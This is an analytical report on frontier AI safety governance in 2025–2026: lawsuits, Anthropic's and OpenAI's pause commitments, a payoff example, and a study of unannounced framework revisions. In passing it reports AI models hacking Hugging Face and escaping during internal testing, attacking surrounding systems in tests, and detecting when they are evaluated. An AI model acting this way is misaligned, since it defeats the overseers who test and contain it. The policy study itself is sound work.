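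An OpenAI spokesperson told reporters that the suit singled the company out over a problem every major AI lab had identified, according to Barmann (2026), in *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance'*. OpenAI also said it had cooperated constructively and would continue to. The case was less than three weeks old in early December, so the state's claims remain allegations.

A win for the state could constrain OpenAI more than an SB 53 fine would, because Bonta is asking the court to order the company to stop its risky practices, and a judge could punish violations of that order. But the case could also give companies a reason to make vaguer safety promises if detailed ones become evidence in court.

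Private groups cannot sue for SB 53's penalties themselves, so they are trying the same route. In Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), four nonprofits, including the consumer advocacy organisation Public Citizen, seek court orders against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and two SpaceX companies. The complaint covers loss-of-control incidents at several developers, which partly answers OpenAI's objection about being singled out.

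### Trusts, foundations and state conditions

Company law can also help enforce a promise by giving a formal power to someone other than management. Anthropic and OpenAI's operating company are public benefit corporations, whose directors must balance shareholders' profits against a stated public purpose. Under Delaware law, generally only shareholders who together own at least 2% of the company can sue to enforce that balance, so members of the public can't sue if they think the directors have neglected safety.

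Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust has more practical power. When Anthropic announced the trust in 2023, it said the trustees would have no financial stake in the company and would choose a growing share of its directors, eventually a majority. The trust chose Jay Kreps, a software executive, in 2024 and Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix, in 2025.

Choosing directors is a slow way to affect a particular release. The trust can demand an outside review of a risk report, but to stop a model it would need directors willing to overrule or replace the chief executive. A large enough supermajority of shareholders can also change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent. The trust therefore protects Anthropic's commitments better against a careless manager than against nearly united investors.

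OpenAI's structure gives its safety committee more direct power, partly because the company needed approval from state officials. The company is incorporated in Delaware and based in California, and in 2025 the attorneys general of both states were reviewing its plan to restructure. That September, they sent its board a joint letter about harm to users, especially children, according to Insurance Journal's *California AG Encouraged by OpenAI’s Stance on Chatbot Harms* (2025).

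They approved the restructuring the following month, with conditions. The nonprofit OpenAI Foundation kept control of the business and the power to appoint and remove its directors. Bonta signed a binding agreement that required an internal committee to review each model's safety and security, according to Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), which summarises Politico's reporting. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, announced that the foundation's Safety and Security Committee could require safeguards or halt a release, even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow the release.

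On paper, this is the strongest internal check at either company. OpenAI's managers cannot remove it by editing the Preparedness Framework, and a state official could go to court if the company ignored the agreement. But the committee does not appear to have publicly blocked a release. After the Hugging Face hack, OpenAI told Nolan that the committee was overseeing its review of the incident, a much milder use of its authority. Halting a release would also have come too late to stop an escape during internal testing. To prevent that, the committee would have needed to require better safeguards for the tests themselves.

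Bonta's lawsuit names both the business and the foundation that controls it as defendants. The state had relied on the foundation's committee to oversee safety.

### Protection for employees who speak up

All of these bodies depend on information, and employees are often the first to have it. SB 53 gives legal force to part of what Anthropic and other companies had promised their staff. A large developer must offer certain employees an anonymous way to report a serious danger or a violation of the law. It must give the person who made the report monthly updates. At least quarterly, it must also share reports with its officers and directors, except that a report accusing an officer or director is not shared with that person.

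These employees can also go directly to the attorney general or a federal authority. The company may not retaliate or use a contract to keep them quiet. If an employee sues and shows that a protected report probably contributed to their dismissal, the company has to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. This demanding standard makes a vague explanation about "performance" riskier for the company.

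The protection covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer on another team who finds a problem has to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which protects reports of legal violations but may not cover a danger that breaks no law. Lawmakers also removed contractors from the bill, which leaves out people like the outside workers who chatted with Anthropic's models for eleven months while the biological filters were off.

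The public can't yet tell how often employees have used these rights. Their reports are exempt from California's public records law, and the attorney general's annual summaries, with names and companies removed, begin in 2027.

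## Promises to pause training or hold back a model

California's law requires a developer to follow its own framework but doesn't set a level of danger at which the developer must stop. If a company finds that it is building a model it can't make safe, usually only its own earlier promise obliges it to stop. The executives who decide whether to keep that promise would also bear the losses from keeping it.

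Engineers can't automate most of the decision to pause training or hold back a model. Software could stop a training run when the model's score on a hacking test passed a set threshold, but people would still have to choose the threshold, judge whether the test measured a real danger, and leave the run off when they could restart it the same afternoon. A pause may come up once in several years and cost months of revenue, whereas a filter blocks thousands of requests a day and no single refusal costs the company much.

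Even OpenAI's emergency stop for misbehaving agents seems to depend on people. OpenAI wrote that its teams get an alert and "are expected to pause the activity" if they can't establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, although Fortune described the stop as automatic. A pause in training affects the whole company rather than one task, and rivals may gain ground while it lasts.

### A payoff example

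Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) uses the prisoner's dilemma from game theory. In this dilemma, each side does better by refusing to cooperate, whatever the other does, yet both do better if they both cooperate than if they both refuse.

Suppose two companies are each close to developing a dangerous model. The payoffs below are invented numbers that combine money and safety, and higher is better. One company's payoff comes first and its rival's second.

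| | Rival pauses | Rival continues |
|---|---|---|
| **Company pauses** | 4, 4 | 0, 5 |
| **Company continues** | 5, 0 | 2, 2 |

If the rival pauses, the company gets 5 by continuing and 4 by pausing. If the rival continues, it gets 2 by continuing and 0 by pausing. Each company does better by continuing whatever the other does, so both continue and get 2 each, when they could have had 4 each by pausing.

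Now suppose both companies have publicly promised to pause, and breaking the promise lowers a company's payoff by 1.5 through lost trust and staff resignations. If the rival pauses, continuing is now worth 3.5, which is less than pausing too, so the company keeps its promise. If the rival continues, continuing is worth 0.5, which is still more than the 0 from pausing alone, so the company breaks its promise despite the damage to its reputation.

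The company also has to guess what the rival will do. If the rival pauses with probability q, and the company loses r by breaking its promise, then pausing is worth 4q on average and continuing is worth 5q + 2(1 − q) − r. When r is between 1 and 2, pausing is better only if q is greater than 2 − r. If r is 1.5, the company needs to think its rival is more likely than not to pause. If r is 1.2, it needs to be more than 80% sure.

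A penalty above 2 would make pausing the better choice whatever the rival did. California's maximum fine is probably far below that. The other way to make a pause more likely is to raise q by giving companies good evidence about what their rivals are doing.

A company may believe that it is more careful than its rivals and that the world is safer with it in the lead. It would then see pausing as bad for safety as well as for profits. The example leaves out this belief, which matters a great deal in practice.

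### Anthropic's pause clause, 2023 to 2026

Anthropic originally promised, in September 2023, to pause scaling or delay release whenever its models outpaced its safety procedures. The promise had an exception for competitors, but according to Williams and Freund in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, it applied only in an "extreme emergency", such as a clearly bad actor scaling so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent.

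Version 2.0, from October 2024, kept the promise not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards but changed how Anthropic would decide whether a model had reached a threshold. Anthropic dropped tests specified in advance and required its staff to make the case that a model was far enough from the threshold. It considered this more practical than having the board approve each set of tests beforehand. This put the burden of proof on the people who wanted to proceed, but it also let the company choose the evidence.

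Version 1.0 would have automatically required stronger safeguards for a model able to copy itself and survive without human help. Version 2.0 weakened this trigger, requiring only more testing and faster preparation.

Version 2.0 also widened the exception. As thezvi quotes it, Anthropic might lower its safeguards if another developer passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent protections. The reasoning was that Anthropic would then add little to the danger. If Anthropic lowered its safeguards, it would have to acknowledge the overall risk and invest significantly in making the case for regulation to the US government.

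Version 2.2, in May 2025, kept the pause promise but changed the ASL-3 security standard so that it no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders. Failing to meet a required standard would trigger a pause, so this change made a pause less likely.

On 24 February 2026, version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy removed the general promise. It kept only a duty to delay "highly capable" models, roughly those that could compress two years of 2018–2024 AI progress into one. The older policy also had a lower threshold, a model that could fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic. The company had promised that at that point it would produce an affirmative case that it had reduced the risks to an acceptable level.

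The duty to delay applies only if Anthropic has a clear lead or strong evidence that its competitors are all safe. Suppose Anthropic and three rivals are all close to such a model, and two rivals have excellent safeguards while the third has hardly any. Anthropic has no clear lead and one rival is unsafe, so it has no duty to delay. This may be the most likely situation in a close race. Under the current version's promise to "strongly consider" a pause, Anthropic would then have to think about pausing but would not have to pause.

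The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision on whether a risk assessment is adequate and what the company does next. If the argument for going ahead depends heavily on how dangerous other companies' models already are, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must also approve the risk report.

### Why Anthropic dropped it

Anthropic's main argument resembles the payoff example, with safety included in the payoffs. Anthropic argues that if a careful developer stops and the others don't, the developers with the weakest protections will set the pace, and the careful one will lose its ability to do useful safety research. It acknowledged that this had not yet happened but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

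Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told TIME that unilateral commitments didn't make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. The chief executives of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had recently suggested that no company could slow down alone without help from regulators, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

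Anthropic also said that thresholds had turned out to be much more ambiguous than it expected. Its models pass most of the quick biology tests, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but passing those tests doesn't show that the risk is high either. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to learn more, but the results were also ambiguous, and more powerful models are available by the time such studies finish. The company had hoped that crossing a threshold would persuade governments and rivals to act, but an uncertain result is unlikely to persuade them.

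Anthropic's third reason was that some of the safeguards for more advanced models might be impossible for one company to put in place alone. It cited RAND's judgement that SL5 security, which is meant to stop top-priority operations by the most capable attackers, is "currently not possible". Anthropic chose not to define its future standards loosely enough to meet easily, because it thought this would defeat their purpose.

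Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0 and wrote the Carnegie Endowment's piece on if-then commitments, gave a less comfortable reason for the change. He wrote that the old policy created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", according to Gallagher in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*. If a test result could halt the company, everyone involved would have a reason to hope the test found no such capabilities. Karnofsky did not think Anthropic had made unreasonable judgements under that pressure.

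Pressure to avoid a pause is plausible. The staff survey that METR criticised was about the lower of the old thresholds. The disputed answer shows how much can depend on a judgement that outsiders would normally never see, though it doesn't prove that anyone was trying to avoid a pause.

These arguments support some changes better than others. RAND's remark was about SL5, but the standard that version 3.0 moved into its industry-wide recommendations was roughly SL4. Ambiguous test results are a weak basis for warning the public, but they needn't prevent a precautionary pause. Anthropic had already switched on its ASL-3 safeguards without proof that a model needed them, though those safeguards were easier to bear than a pause would be.

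### What the critics objected to

Few critics wanted Anthropic to stop just because it had said it would. Oliver Habryka, a prominent critic quoted by thezvi, called the old policy "obviously unworkable" and thought Anthropic was right to abandon it. He also thought the company should be held accountable for breaking a promise it should never have published.

Critics complain that people had relied on the promise. Habryka says Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company to a mast, like Odysseus, who had himself tied up so that he could not steer towards the Sirens. When someone complained that the policy didn't specify when Anthropic would pause, Evan Hubinger, a senior researcher there, replied that the conditions were "very clear". After the revision, a board member wrote in favour of more flexible responses over "tying [ourselves] to the mast",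 Semafor reported. Hubinger defends his reply by saying he had claimed only that the policy drew clear lines, not that they would never change.

Anthropic's written policy always allowed revisions, so the employees who described it as binding were promising more than it required. But Anthropic benefited from the impression that it was bound. Some people who feared advanced AI accepted the company's work because they saw the pause clause as a compromise that let Anthropic keep building until a test showed it had to stop.

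thezvi also argues that the new policy goes well beyond the old exception. Under version 2.0, Anthropic could relax its safeguards after a careless rival had crossed a threshold or was about to. Under version 3.0, it can be the first to cross. This seems to be the strongest objection to the collective-action argument, because the old exception already covered the case of the reckless competitor.

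Williams and Freund give the best reply. They argue that Anthropic could have kept the promise and used the exception later, but would then have had a reason to claim that its model added little danger even if that wasn't true. They had already doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, and they prefer an openly weaker policy to a strong one that the company would not follow.

They still saw a loss, because a pause would have been a sacrifice, and therefore a believable sign that Anthropic thought the danger was serious. If Anthropic instead called the danger unacceptable in a risk report and justified release anyway, the report would probably get much less attention. They also worried that other companies would copy the weaker promise without the new reporting. They thought Anthropic could have added unconditional commitments that placed little burden on it, such as requiring board approval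 to release any model above a certain level of ability.

### How the competitor clauses compare

OpenAI added its clause in the April 2025 revision announced in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025). *OpenAI says it may adjust its safety requirements* (2025) quotes the conditions. Google DeepMind wrote in the February 2025 version of its framework that its adoption of the protocols might depend on whether others in the field adopted similar ones.

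| Clause | Condition | Discretion left to the company | Duty to disclose |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2025 | A rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards | OpenAI judges whether the risks have changed and whether relaxing would meaningfully add to them; its safeguards must remain more protective | Must publicly acknowledge the adjustment |
| Google DeepMind, February 2025 | Others do not adopt similar protocols | Very wide, with no particular event as a trigger | No specific promise to announce it |
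| Anthropic, version 2.0 | A rival passes a threshold, or is about to, without equivalent safeguards | Anthropic judges the rival's progress and its own added risk | Must acknowledge the overall risk and press for regulation |
| Anthropic, version 3.0 | Delay is due only with a clear lead or if all relevant rivals are safe | Anthropic uses its "best judgment" about rivals | Must explain the comparison in a risk report if it judges industry-wide risk to be high and relies on the comparison |

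OpenAI's condition is the easiest for outsiders to check because it depends on a release, which is public. Version 2.0 of Anthropic's policy would have let the company act on a possibly mistaken belief that a rival was about to cross a threshold.

Version 3.0 also reverses the starting point of the other clauses, under which a company begins with strong safeguards and may relax them if a rival is careless. Anthropic now starts from a lower level and promises more if its rivals are careful or far behind. The duty to delay applies only when Anthropic has strong evidence, so a lack of information tends to favour going ahead.

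Anthropic also made a smaller promise to make a significant effort to match a competitor's new protection if it is significantly better and Anthropic could match it at similar or lower cost. Anthropic need not delay a model in the meantime.

### OpenAI's pause in August 2026

Two events led OpenAI to slow down, and only one involved a threshold in its framework. After its models hacked Hugging Face in July, the company stopped its frontier models from working in research clusters wherever they could run code or use tools with internet access. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that smaller-scale training and evaluations continued while the largest planned runs remained on hold.

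The other event was a set of test results for Astra. News reports differ on whether Astra reached the Critical level for hacking or only came near it, mostly because OpenAI's statements changed over time. Constantin's article on the framework rewrite contains both versions. On 7 August, OpenAI wrote in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it "cannot rule out" the Critical level. On 18 August it wrote that Astra "may meet" that level, and on 1 September that Astra "meets" it.

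A model is Critical if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended real systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets given only a general goal. Astra scored 100% on a public test of turning known flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that the model had seen the answers in training, so it built another test from 20 more recent flaws in V8, the software that runs code in the Chrome browser. During that test, Astra found and exploited two unreported flaws. In separate expert-led tests, it broke out of a hardened browser and took full control of a hardened operating system.

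OpenAI said it would slow work on Astra until it had the right safeguards, as its framework required, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). It paused only the Astra work that didn't yet meet its new security rules, and it moved safety research to the new systems first. This partial pause may have complied with the framework, since OpenAI itself specifies the safeguards that end a halt, but outsiders can't easily tell.

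The largest held-back training run restarted on 28 August, three weeks after the announcement about Astra. Four days later, OpenAI said the safeguards were sufficient for release, but it was still holding back some smaller experiments.

The time seems to have produced better protections. In a test modelled on the Hugging Face hack, GPT-5.6 Sol without its production safeguards tried to attack the surrounding systems 56% of the time, while Astra never did. Astra also refused 91.5% of requests in tests designed to trick it into helping with hacking, up from 59% for Sol. However, OpenAI designed the first test after learning how the earlier models had failed. Models are also getting better at detecting when they are being tested, which makes a perfect score less reassuring.

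OpenAI limited access to Astra's strongest hacking abilities at release. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) points out that this also blocked some legitimate work by organisations trying to fix their own security weaknesses.

The commercial cost is harder to see. OpenAI said the new security work had caused great cost and delay to its research. Yet *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reports that by 11 September, Astra was using so much computing power that OpenAI had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan. A pause of a few weeks had evidently not driven customers away.

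### The unfinished rewrite

On 18 August, eleven days after its first statement on Astra, OpenAI announced that it would revise the Preparedness Framework. The company wanted the rules to cover all of training as well as release, because the Hugging Face hack had happened during a test. That is a good reason to revise the framework, but it meant that OpenAI began changing the framework just as its strictest rule first applied.

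OpenAI cleared Astra for release under the April 2025 text, which still appears to be in force. Until OpenAI publishes a new version, outsiders can't know whether the rule for Critical models will become stricter, looser or conditional on what competitors do.

It is also unclear who will apply it. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI disbanded its preparedness team in July, which had assessed catastrophic risks. OpenAI disputes this and says the team still exists, according to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026).

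### Anthropic's delays without a pause clause

Anthropic also held models back in 2026, after removing its general promise to do so. It delayed general access to its Mythos-class models. In August it said it had no plan to release the more powerful Model 2, though it was not slowing development broadly, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026).

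On 30 November, Dario Amodei announced that Anthropic would pause the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). That week's news also included Anthropic's six-week delay to its latest model.

Anthropic gave up some revenue by holding back the model because its leaders thought it should. No published clause seems to have required the company to do so. Its remaining duty to delay concerns models that could automate research, and Williams and Freund found that version 3.0 of its policy had removed the references to hacking.

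A pause in general release is a much smaller step than a pause in training. The company can keep improving the model and, unless it decides otherwise, using it internally. Pausing release protects the public from people who would misuse the model, but it does little about a model that escapes during testing or AI research that moves faster than anyone can check.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) thinks the industry must slow down, but he calls stopping AI development altogether "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build AI first. He writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that it couldn't build AI safely. This promise takes effect only if the company's leaders change their minds, and outsiders can't test whether they have.

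### Was the 2024 prediction right?

According to Gallagher, Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht argued in July 2024 that companies could and would discard such policies "once they become inconvenient". They expected pressure from investors and suppliers of computing power, who pay for enormous training runs and would not tolerate promises that cut into their returns, so even a company that cared about safety would have to behave much like one that only wanted profit.

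Skeptics were right about Anthropic's pause clause, and perhaps even too generous, because the company dropped it before it had forced a single pause, while the inconvenience was still only expected. Habryka had set up a prediction market on whether Anthropic's commitments would ever make it pause, and by the time version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy came out, the odds were close to zero.

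OpenAI's experience fits the prediction less well. When its Critical rule became inconvenient, the company slowed down and cited the rule as a reason. Anthropic's delays are also some evidence against the idea that investors leave no room for restraint. However, all of these episodes were short or limited to release, and OpenAI had more demand for Astra than it could serve. They don't show what would happen if a company had to stop for a year while a rival took its customers.

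Anthropic held back more after dropping its clause than before, but that doesn't show that written promises don't matter. Its models in 2026 were far more dangerous than those of 2023, so its leaders had more reason to hold back. They might have held back just as much with the clause in place, and perhaps for longer.

The delays show that a norm can persist after the text that expressed it is removed. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, explained the August pause by writing that "we always said we would take action" if abilities outpaced safety, as quoted in SmarterX's *OpenAI pauses frontier AI training*. He was appealing to a general understanding, and much of the two-week pause came from that understanding and from the shock of the hack, which Altman called the first security breach he had felt "viscerally".

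A norm of this kind is hard for anyone else to rely on. In the payoff example, a company pauses only if it is confident enough that its rival will pause too. It can get that confidence in advance from a promise with a clear trigger, but not from a pause that depends on how an executive feels after an accident. If-then commitments were also originally meant to prompt action before anyone was hurt, whereas OpenAI stopped its training runs after Hugging Face had already been hacked.

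### Proposals for a shared limit

By late 2026, leaders at both companies were asking for limits that would also apply to their rivals. Siddiqui reports that Altman, at a September staff meeting, discussed a voluntary pause coordinated with other developers. Amodei's November essay proposes laws that would include limits on how fast AI systems can improve themselves.

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, made the most specific proposal. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, quotes him as suggesting that developers commit not to cross certain limits until they reach a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI, such as a successor to today's method of reading a model's written reasoning. The limits would be based partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text (lower is better). Pachocki expects surprising new abilities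 at a log-perplexity of around 0.68 to 0.7.

Davidmanheim points out that comparing companies this way is misleading because Anthropic's models split the same text into more tokens than OpenAI's do. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, with a total error of 120 units. If the first divides the passage into 150 tokens and the second into 180, their errors per token are 0.8 and about 0.67, so only the second would appear to have crossed a limit of 0.7. Measuring the error per character would remove this distortion, though companies could still disagree about which text to use.

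On 30 November, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control over the future. *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* (Faisal, 2026) reports that they called this a commitment every frontier lab should be willing to make. They also argued that a company holding back alone can fall behind competitors (*OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI*, 2026). OpenAI has not yet named the first limit or the evidence a developer would need before exceeding it.

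## How frameworks are revised and how much change goes unannounced

Anthropic published a new version of its policy in February 2026 that replaced the wording of its promise to pause training, so it did not have to break the promise. Any developer can do the same with a commitment it wrote itself. A framework's value therefore depends partly on how easily the company can change it and whether outsiders will notice.

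### Who approves a change and how outsiders hear of it

Anthropic's board has to approve changes to its policy, but the public may not see a new version until the day it takes effect, because Anthropic doesn't have to publish it earlier. Other developers are vaguer about who decides. Stelling and colleagues found that Google DeepMind's framework leaves updates to "appropriate corporate governance bodies" without naming any. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* has a section on how OpenAI updates and approves it.

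Legal and voluntary rules can affect each other. Microsoft used to promise an explicit discussion of how to improve its framework every six months, but since February 2026 it has promised one at least every twelve months. Its changelog, which Zhu quotes, described this as "adjusting the update cadence to align with regulatory obligations". Microsoft seems to have relaxed a stricter voluntary promise to match the legal minimum. Anthropic's legal document, by contrast, follows its voluntary one. The company revised its threshold for automated research in the voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy on 8 July 2026 and made a matching change in its legal document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, on 24 July.

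Seven of the twelve developers with frameworks have issued at least one new version, which makes nineteen revisions in all. Zhu sorts the developers' accounts of them into four forms:

- **Redline:** a full marked-up copy (five revisions, all Anthropic's)
- **Itemised list:** a changelog with separate entries (six revisions)
- **Narrative:** prose about the revision, usually an announcement post (four revisions)
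- **None:** no account at all (four revisions, all xAI's)

The amount of detail also varies within one company. Anthropic's changelog entry for version 3.0 is two sentences that call the update "a comprehensive rewrite" and link to a post about it.

Zhu found nine files that developers had replaced without changing the version number. Most of the differences were trivial, such as a corrected surname, but Meta's March 2025 replacement, still labelled version 1.1, changed two commitments. Meta deleted the words "match or" from its statement of scope, so the framework no longer covered a model that equalled the leading models without exceeding them. Meta also changed what triggers its promise not to release a model.

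### How Zhu counted the changes

Zhu compared the old and new texts for twelve of the nineteen revisions to see how much a reader could learn about each revision from the developer's own account of it. Zhu left out the five with redlines, which show every change, and two from early 2025.

Zhu compared the older and newer texts one commitment at a time, matching each older commitment with its newer counterpart and then looking for new ones. This produced 710 entries, which Zhu classified as unchanged, stronger, weaker, removed, moved to another document, or new. Zhu counted a commitment as weaker if it got stronger in one way and weaker in another.

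A change is material if it alters what the commitment covers, what triggers it, who is involved, how binding it is, what the company discloses, or what follows from a result. Replacing "will" with "may" is material, while renumbering a section is not. Dropping an item from a list that begins with "including" is material, but dropping one that follows "for example" usually isn't, because the rule it illustrated still applies.

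For each material change, Zhu asked whether someone who read only the company's account would learn that this commitment had changed, and in which direction. If so, the change counted as announced. If the company mentioned the commitment, or its general type, but not the direction or substance of the change, the change was partly announced. If the company didn't mention even the type, the change was silent. Zhu considered only the company's own publications, so an employee's post in a personal capacity did not count.

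The silent revision rate then comes in two versions:

- Strict rate = (silent + partly announced) ÷ all material changes
- Lenient rate = silent ÷ all material changes

When Anthropic rewrote its framework from version 2.2 to version 3.0, it made 86 material changes. It announced 28 of them, partly announced 31 and did not announce 27. The unannounced share is 31%, or 67% if partly announced changes count as unannounced.

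Zhu counted the loss of the general pause promise in that rewrite as announced, because Anthropic discussed it at length. Zhu also applied this label, fairly generously, to the loss of a line promising that "in the security context, we will delete model weights". The post didn't mention deleting weights, but it did explain that Anthropic was giving up firm unilateral commitments as a group.

Anthropic announced only part of a change to when it must test its models. Its old policy required a full assessment after a fourfold increase in effective compute, a measure that combines computing power with improvements in training methods. Anthropic said it would publish risk reports every three to six months, but did not mention that it had dropped the fourfold trigger.

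Among the unannounced changes, Anthropic dropped a promise to keep a list of further capabilities that might need stronger safeguards. It also removed detailed plans for security audits, including independent tests by leading experts. The Frontier Compliance Framework still has a shorter, more general passage on testing security controls, but Anthropic's account of the revision doesn't direct readers to it.

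### What the twelve comparisons found

Developers gave some account of what changed in eight of the twelve revisions. Those eight contained 392 material changes, of which 252 were silent or only partly announced, a strict rate of 64% (95% confidence interval 59% to 69%). The lenient rate, which counts only the 118 silent changes, is 30%. In the 134 partly announced changes, about a third of the total, the company pointed to the right area but didn't identify the change itself.

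| Revision | Form of account | Weakened, removed or moved | Strengthened | Added | Strict rate | Lenient rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic 1.0 to 2.0 | Itemised | 47 | 10 | 22 | 0.56 | 0.15 |
| Anthropic 2.2 to 3.0 | Narrative | 56 | 4 | 26 | 0.67 | 0.31 |
| OpenAI Beta to 2 | Itemised | 30 | 2 | 10 | 0.57 | 0.24 |
| Google DeepMind 2.0 to 3.0 | Narrative | 17 | 7 | 8 | 0.75 | 0.41 |
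| Google DeepMind 3.0 to 3.1 | Itemised | 6 | 10 | 11 | 0.48 | 0.11 |
| Meta 1.1 to 2 | Itemised | 11 | 13 | 57 | 0.67 | 0.42 |
| Microsoft 1 to February 2026 | Itemised | 9 | 4 | 8 | 0.86 | 0.62 |
| Naver 2024 to 2.0 | Narrative | 11 | 4 | 9 | 0.71 | 0.25 |
| xAI, 10 to 20 February 2025 | None | 1 | 0 | 0 | – | – |
| xAI, February to August 2025 | None | 17 | 10 | 7 | – | – |
| xAI, August to December 2025 | None | 1 | 3 | 5 | – | – |
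| xAI, December 2025 to June 2026 | None | 24 | 10 | 10 | – | – |

xAI has no rate because it published nothing to compare the changes with. That makes it the least open of the seven, although a careless reader of the table might take the dashes for a clean record.

Longer announcements did not disclose much more of what had changed. Anthropic's account of version 3.0 ran to 14,274 words and left two thirds of the changes at least partly unannounced. Google DeepMind's account of version 3.1 had only 358 words, yet that revision has the lowest strict rate of unannounced changes among the eight. The number of separate items a company listed seems to matter more than length, though with only eight revisions the pattern could easily be chance. Itemised lists had a somewhat lower unannounced rate than narratives (61% against 70%), but that gap could also be chance.

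The rate also depends on how finely one divides the text. Splitting one promise into three, all covered by the same vague changelog sentence, turns one partly announced change into three. Zhu therefore repeated the count by section, treating a section as announced if the company had announced any change in it. The strict rate fell to 49% and the lenient rate to 20%. Readers can therefore rely on announcements more to find which sections to reread than to learn what happened to a particular promise.

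The strict rate was 60% for the three revisions before California's law took effect and 67% for the five after. These are different companies revising different documents, so the rise means little, but there is no sign of a fall.

### What a redline adds

Zhu also examined one revision that had a redline, from version 3.0 to version 3.1 of Anthropic's policy, to see what the redline added. The redline marked all five material changes. A reader with only the changelog and the note on Anthropic's website would have missed one of those changes, and would have known about another but not its direction.

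Even with a redline, finding the important changes takes work. This one had fifteen marked passages, six of them editorial, and no indication of which of the other nine mattered. Anthropic called the revision minor and wrote that its main edits did not significantly change the policy's substance, but Zhu coded four commitments as weaker and one as new.

A clarification can change what a commitment requires. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's framework set a threshold of two years' AI progress in one year. Some readers might have taken this to mean doubling researchers' productivity, and others to mean doubling the overall rate of progress. Version 3.1 specified the overall rate. In July, version 3.4 added that a model would not cross the threshold if overall progress were steady or slowing, even if progress were dramatically faster than it would have been without AI.

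Suppose progress would have slowed to half its former speed without AI tools, and the tools restore it to that speed. AI has then doubled the rate of progress compared with a world without it, but the threshold isn't crossed because the overall rate hasn't risen. Anthropic argued that in such a case the trend might simply continue, while the threshold is meant to catch the start of a dramatic acceleration. That may be what the company always meant, but for anyone who read version 3.0 as counting a doubling relative to a world without AI, the threshold has become harder to cross.

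Zhu proposes requiring developers to list every material change to a commitment and state whether it strengthens or weakens the commitment. A redline would meet the requirement. A company could still weaken its framework, but it would have to identify each promise it had weakened.

### Whether frameworks are getting weaker

Zhu traced 306 material changes to existing commitments. In 230 of them (75%), the developer weakened the commitment, removed it or moved it elsewhere. Nine of the twelve revisions weakened more commitments than they strengthened.

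That figure excludes the 173 new commitments. With them included, weakenings make up about 48% of all material changes. Neither percentage suits every purpose. A new promise to publish a report does not make up for a lost promise to pause, but a count that ignores new promises makes any company that replaces old ones look worse than it is.

Meta's new framework contains far more commitments than its old one. The revision added 57, strengthened 13 and weakened 11. Google DeepMind's version 3.1 also mostly strengthened or added commitments. xAI's December 2025 revision is the remaining exception, but it changed only four existing commitments.

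Weakenings were also less visible than strengthenings. On the strict reading, 70% of weakenings were silent (130 of 187), compared with 52% of strengthenings (28 of 54). The difference is unlikely to be due to chance if each change is treated as independent, and it is in the same direction in seven of the eight revisions that came with an account of the changes. The pattern holds even for Google DeepMind's version 3.1, where the company fully announced eight of its ten strengthenings and none of its six weakenings.

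On the lenient reading, however, the gap nearly disappears, with 33% of weakenings and 30% of strengthenings counted as silent. Companies mentioned the general subject about equally often in both cases, but they left out the direction or substance for 37% of weakenings and only 22% of strengthenings. A changelog entry such as "adjusting the update cadence" is accurate but leaves unclear whether the company will now review its framework more or less often.

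Zhu considers two explanations from the study of organisations. The people who write a changelog may record the changes they set out to make and miss the side effects, but there is no obvious reason for the resulting gaps to favour the company. Alternatively, organisations may tend to show outsiders their best side, which would produce the lopsided pattern. Zhu thinks the evidence fits the second explanation better but does not infer that anyone meant to hide anything. That seems right, although the pattern depends on the distinction between announced and partly announced changes, where the study's coders disagreed most.

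### Four changes, before and after

| Developer and revision | Before | After | What the developer announced |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, April 2025 | OpenAI will "continue to enable external research and government access" | OpenAI may use outside evaluators at its discretion | Nothing about this change in a twelve-item changelog |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | AI progress "substantially accelerating (e.g. 2x) from 2020-2024 rates" | AI progress "substantially accelerating from historical rates" | That it had "sharpened" its definitions |
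| Meta, April 2026 | "Do not release" a high-risk model | "Deploy with mitigations" | Exactly this change |
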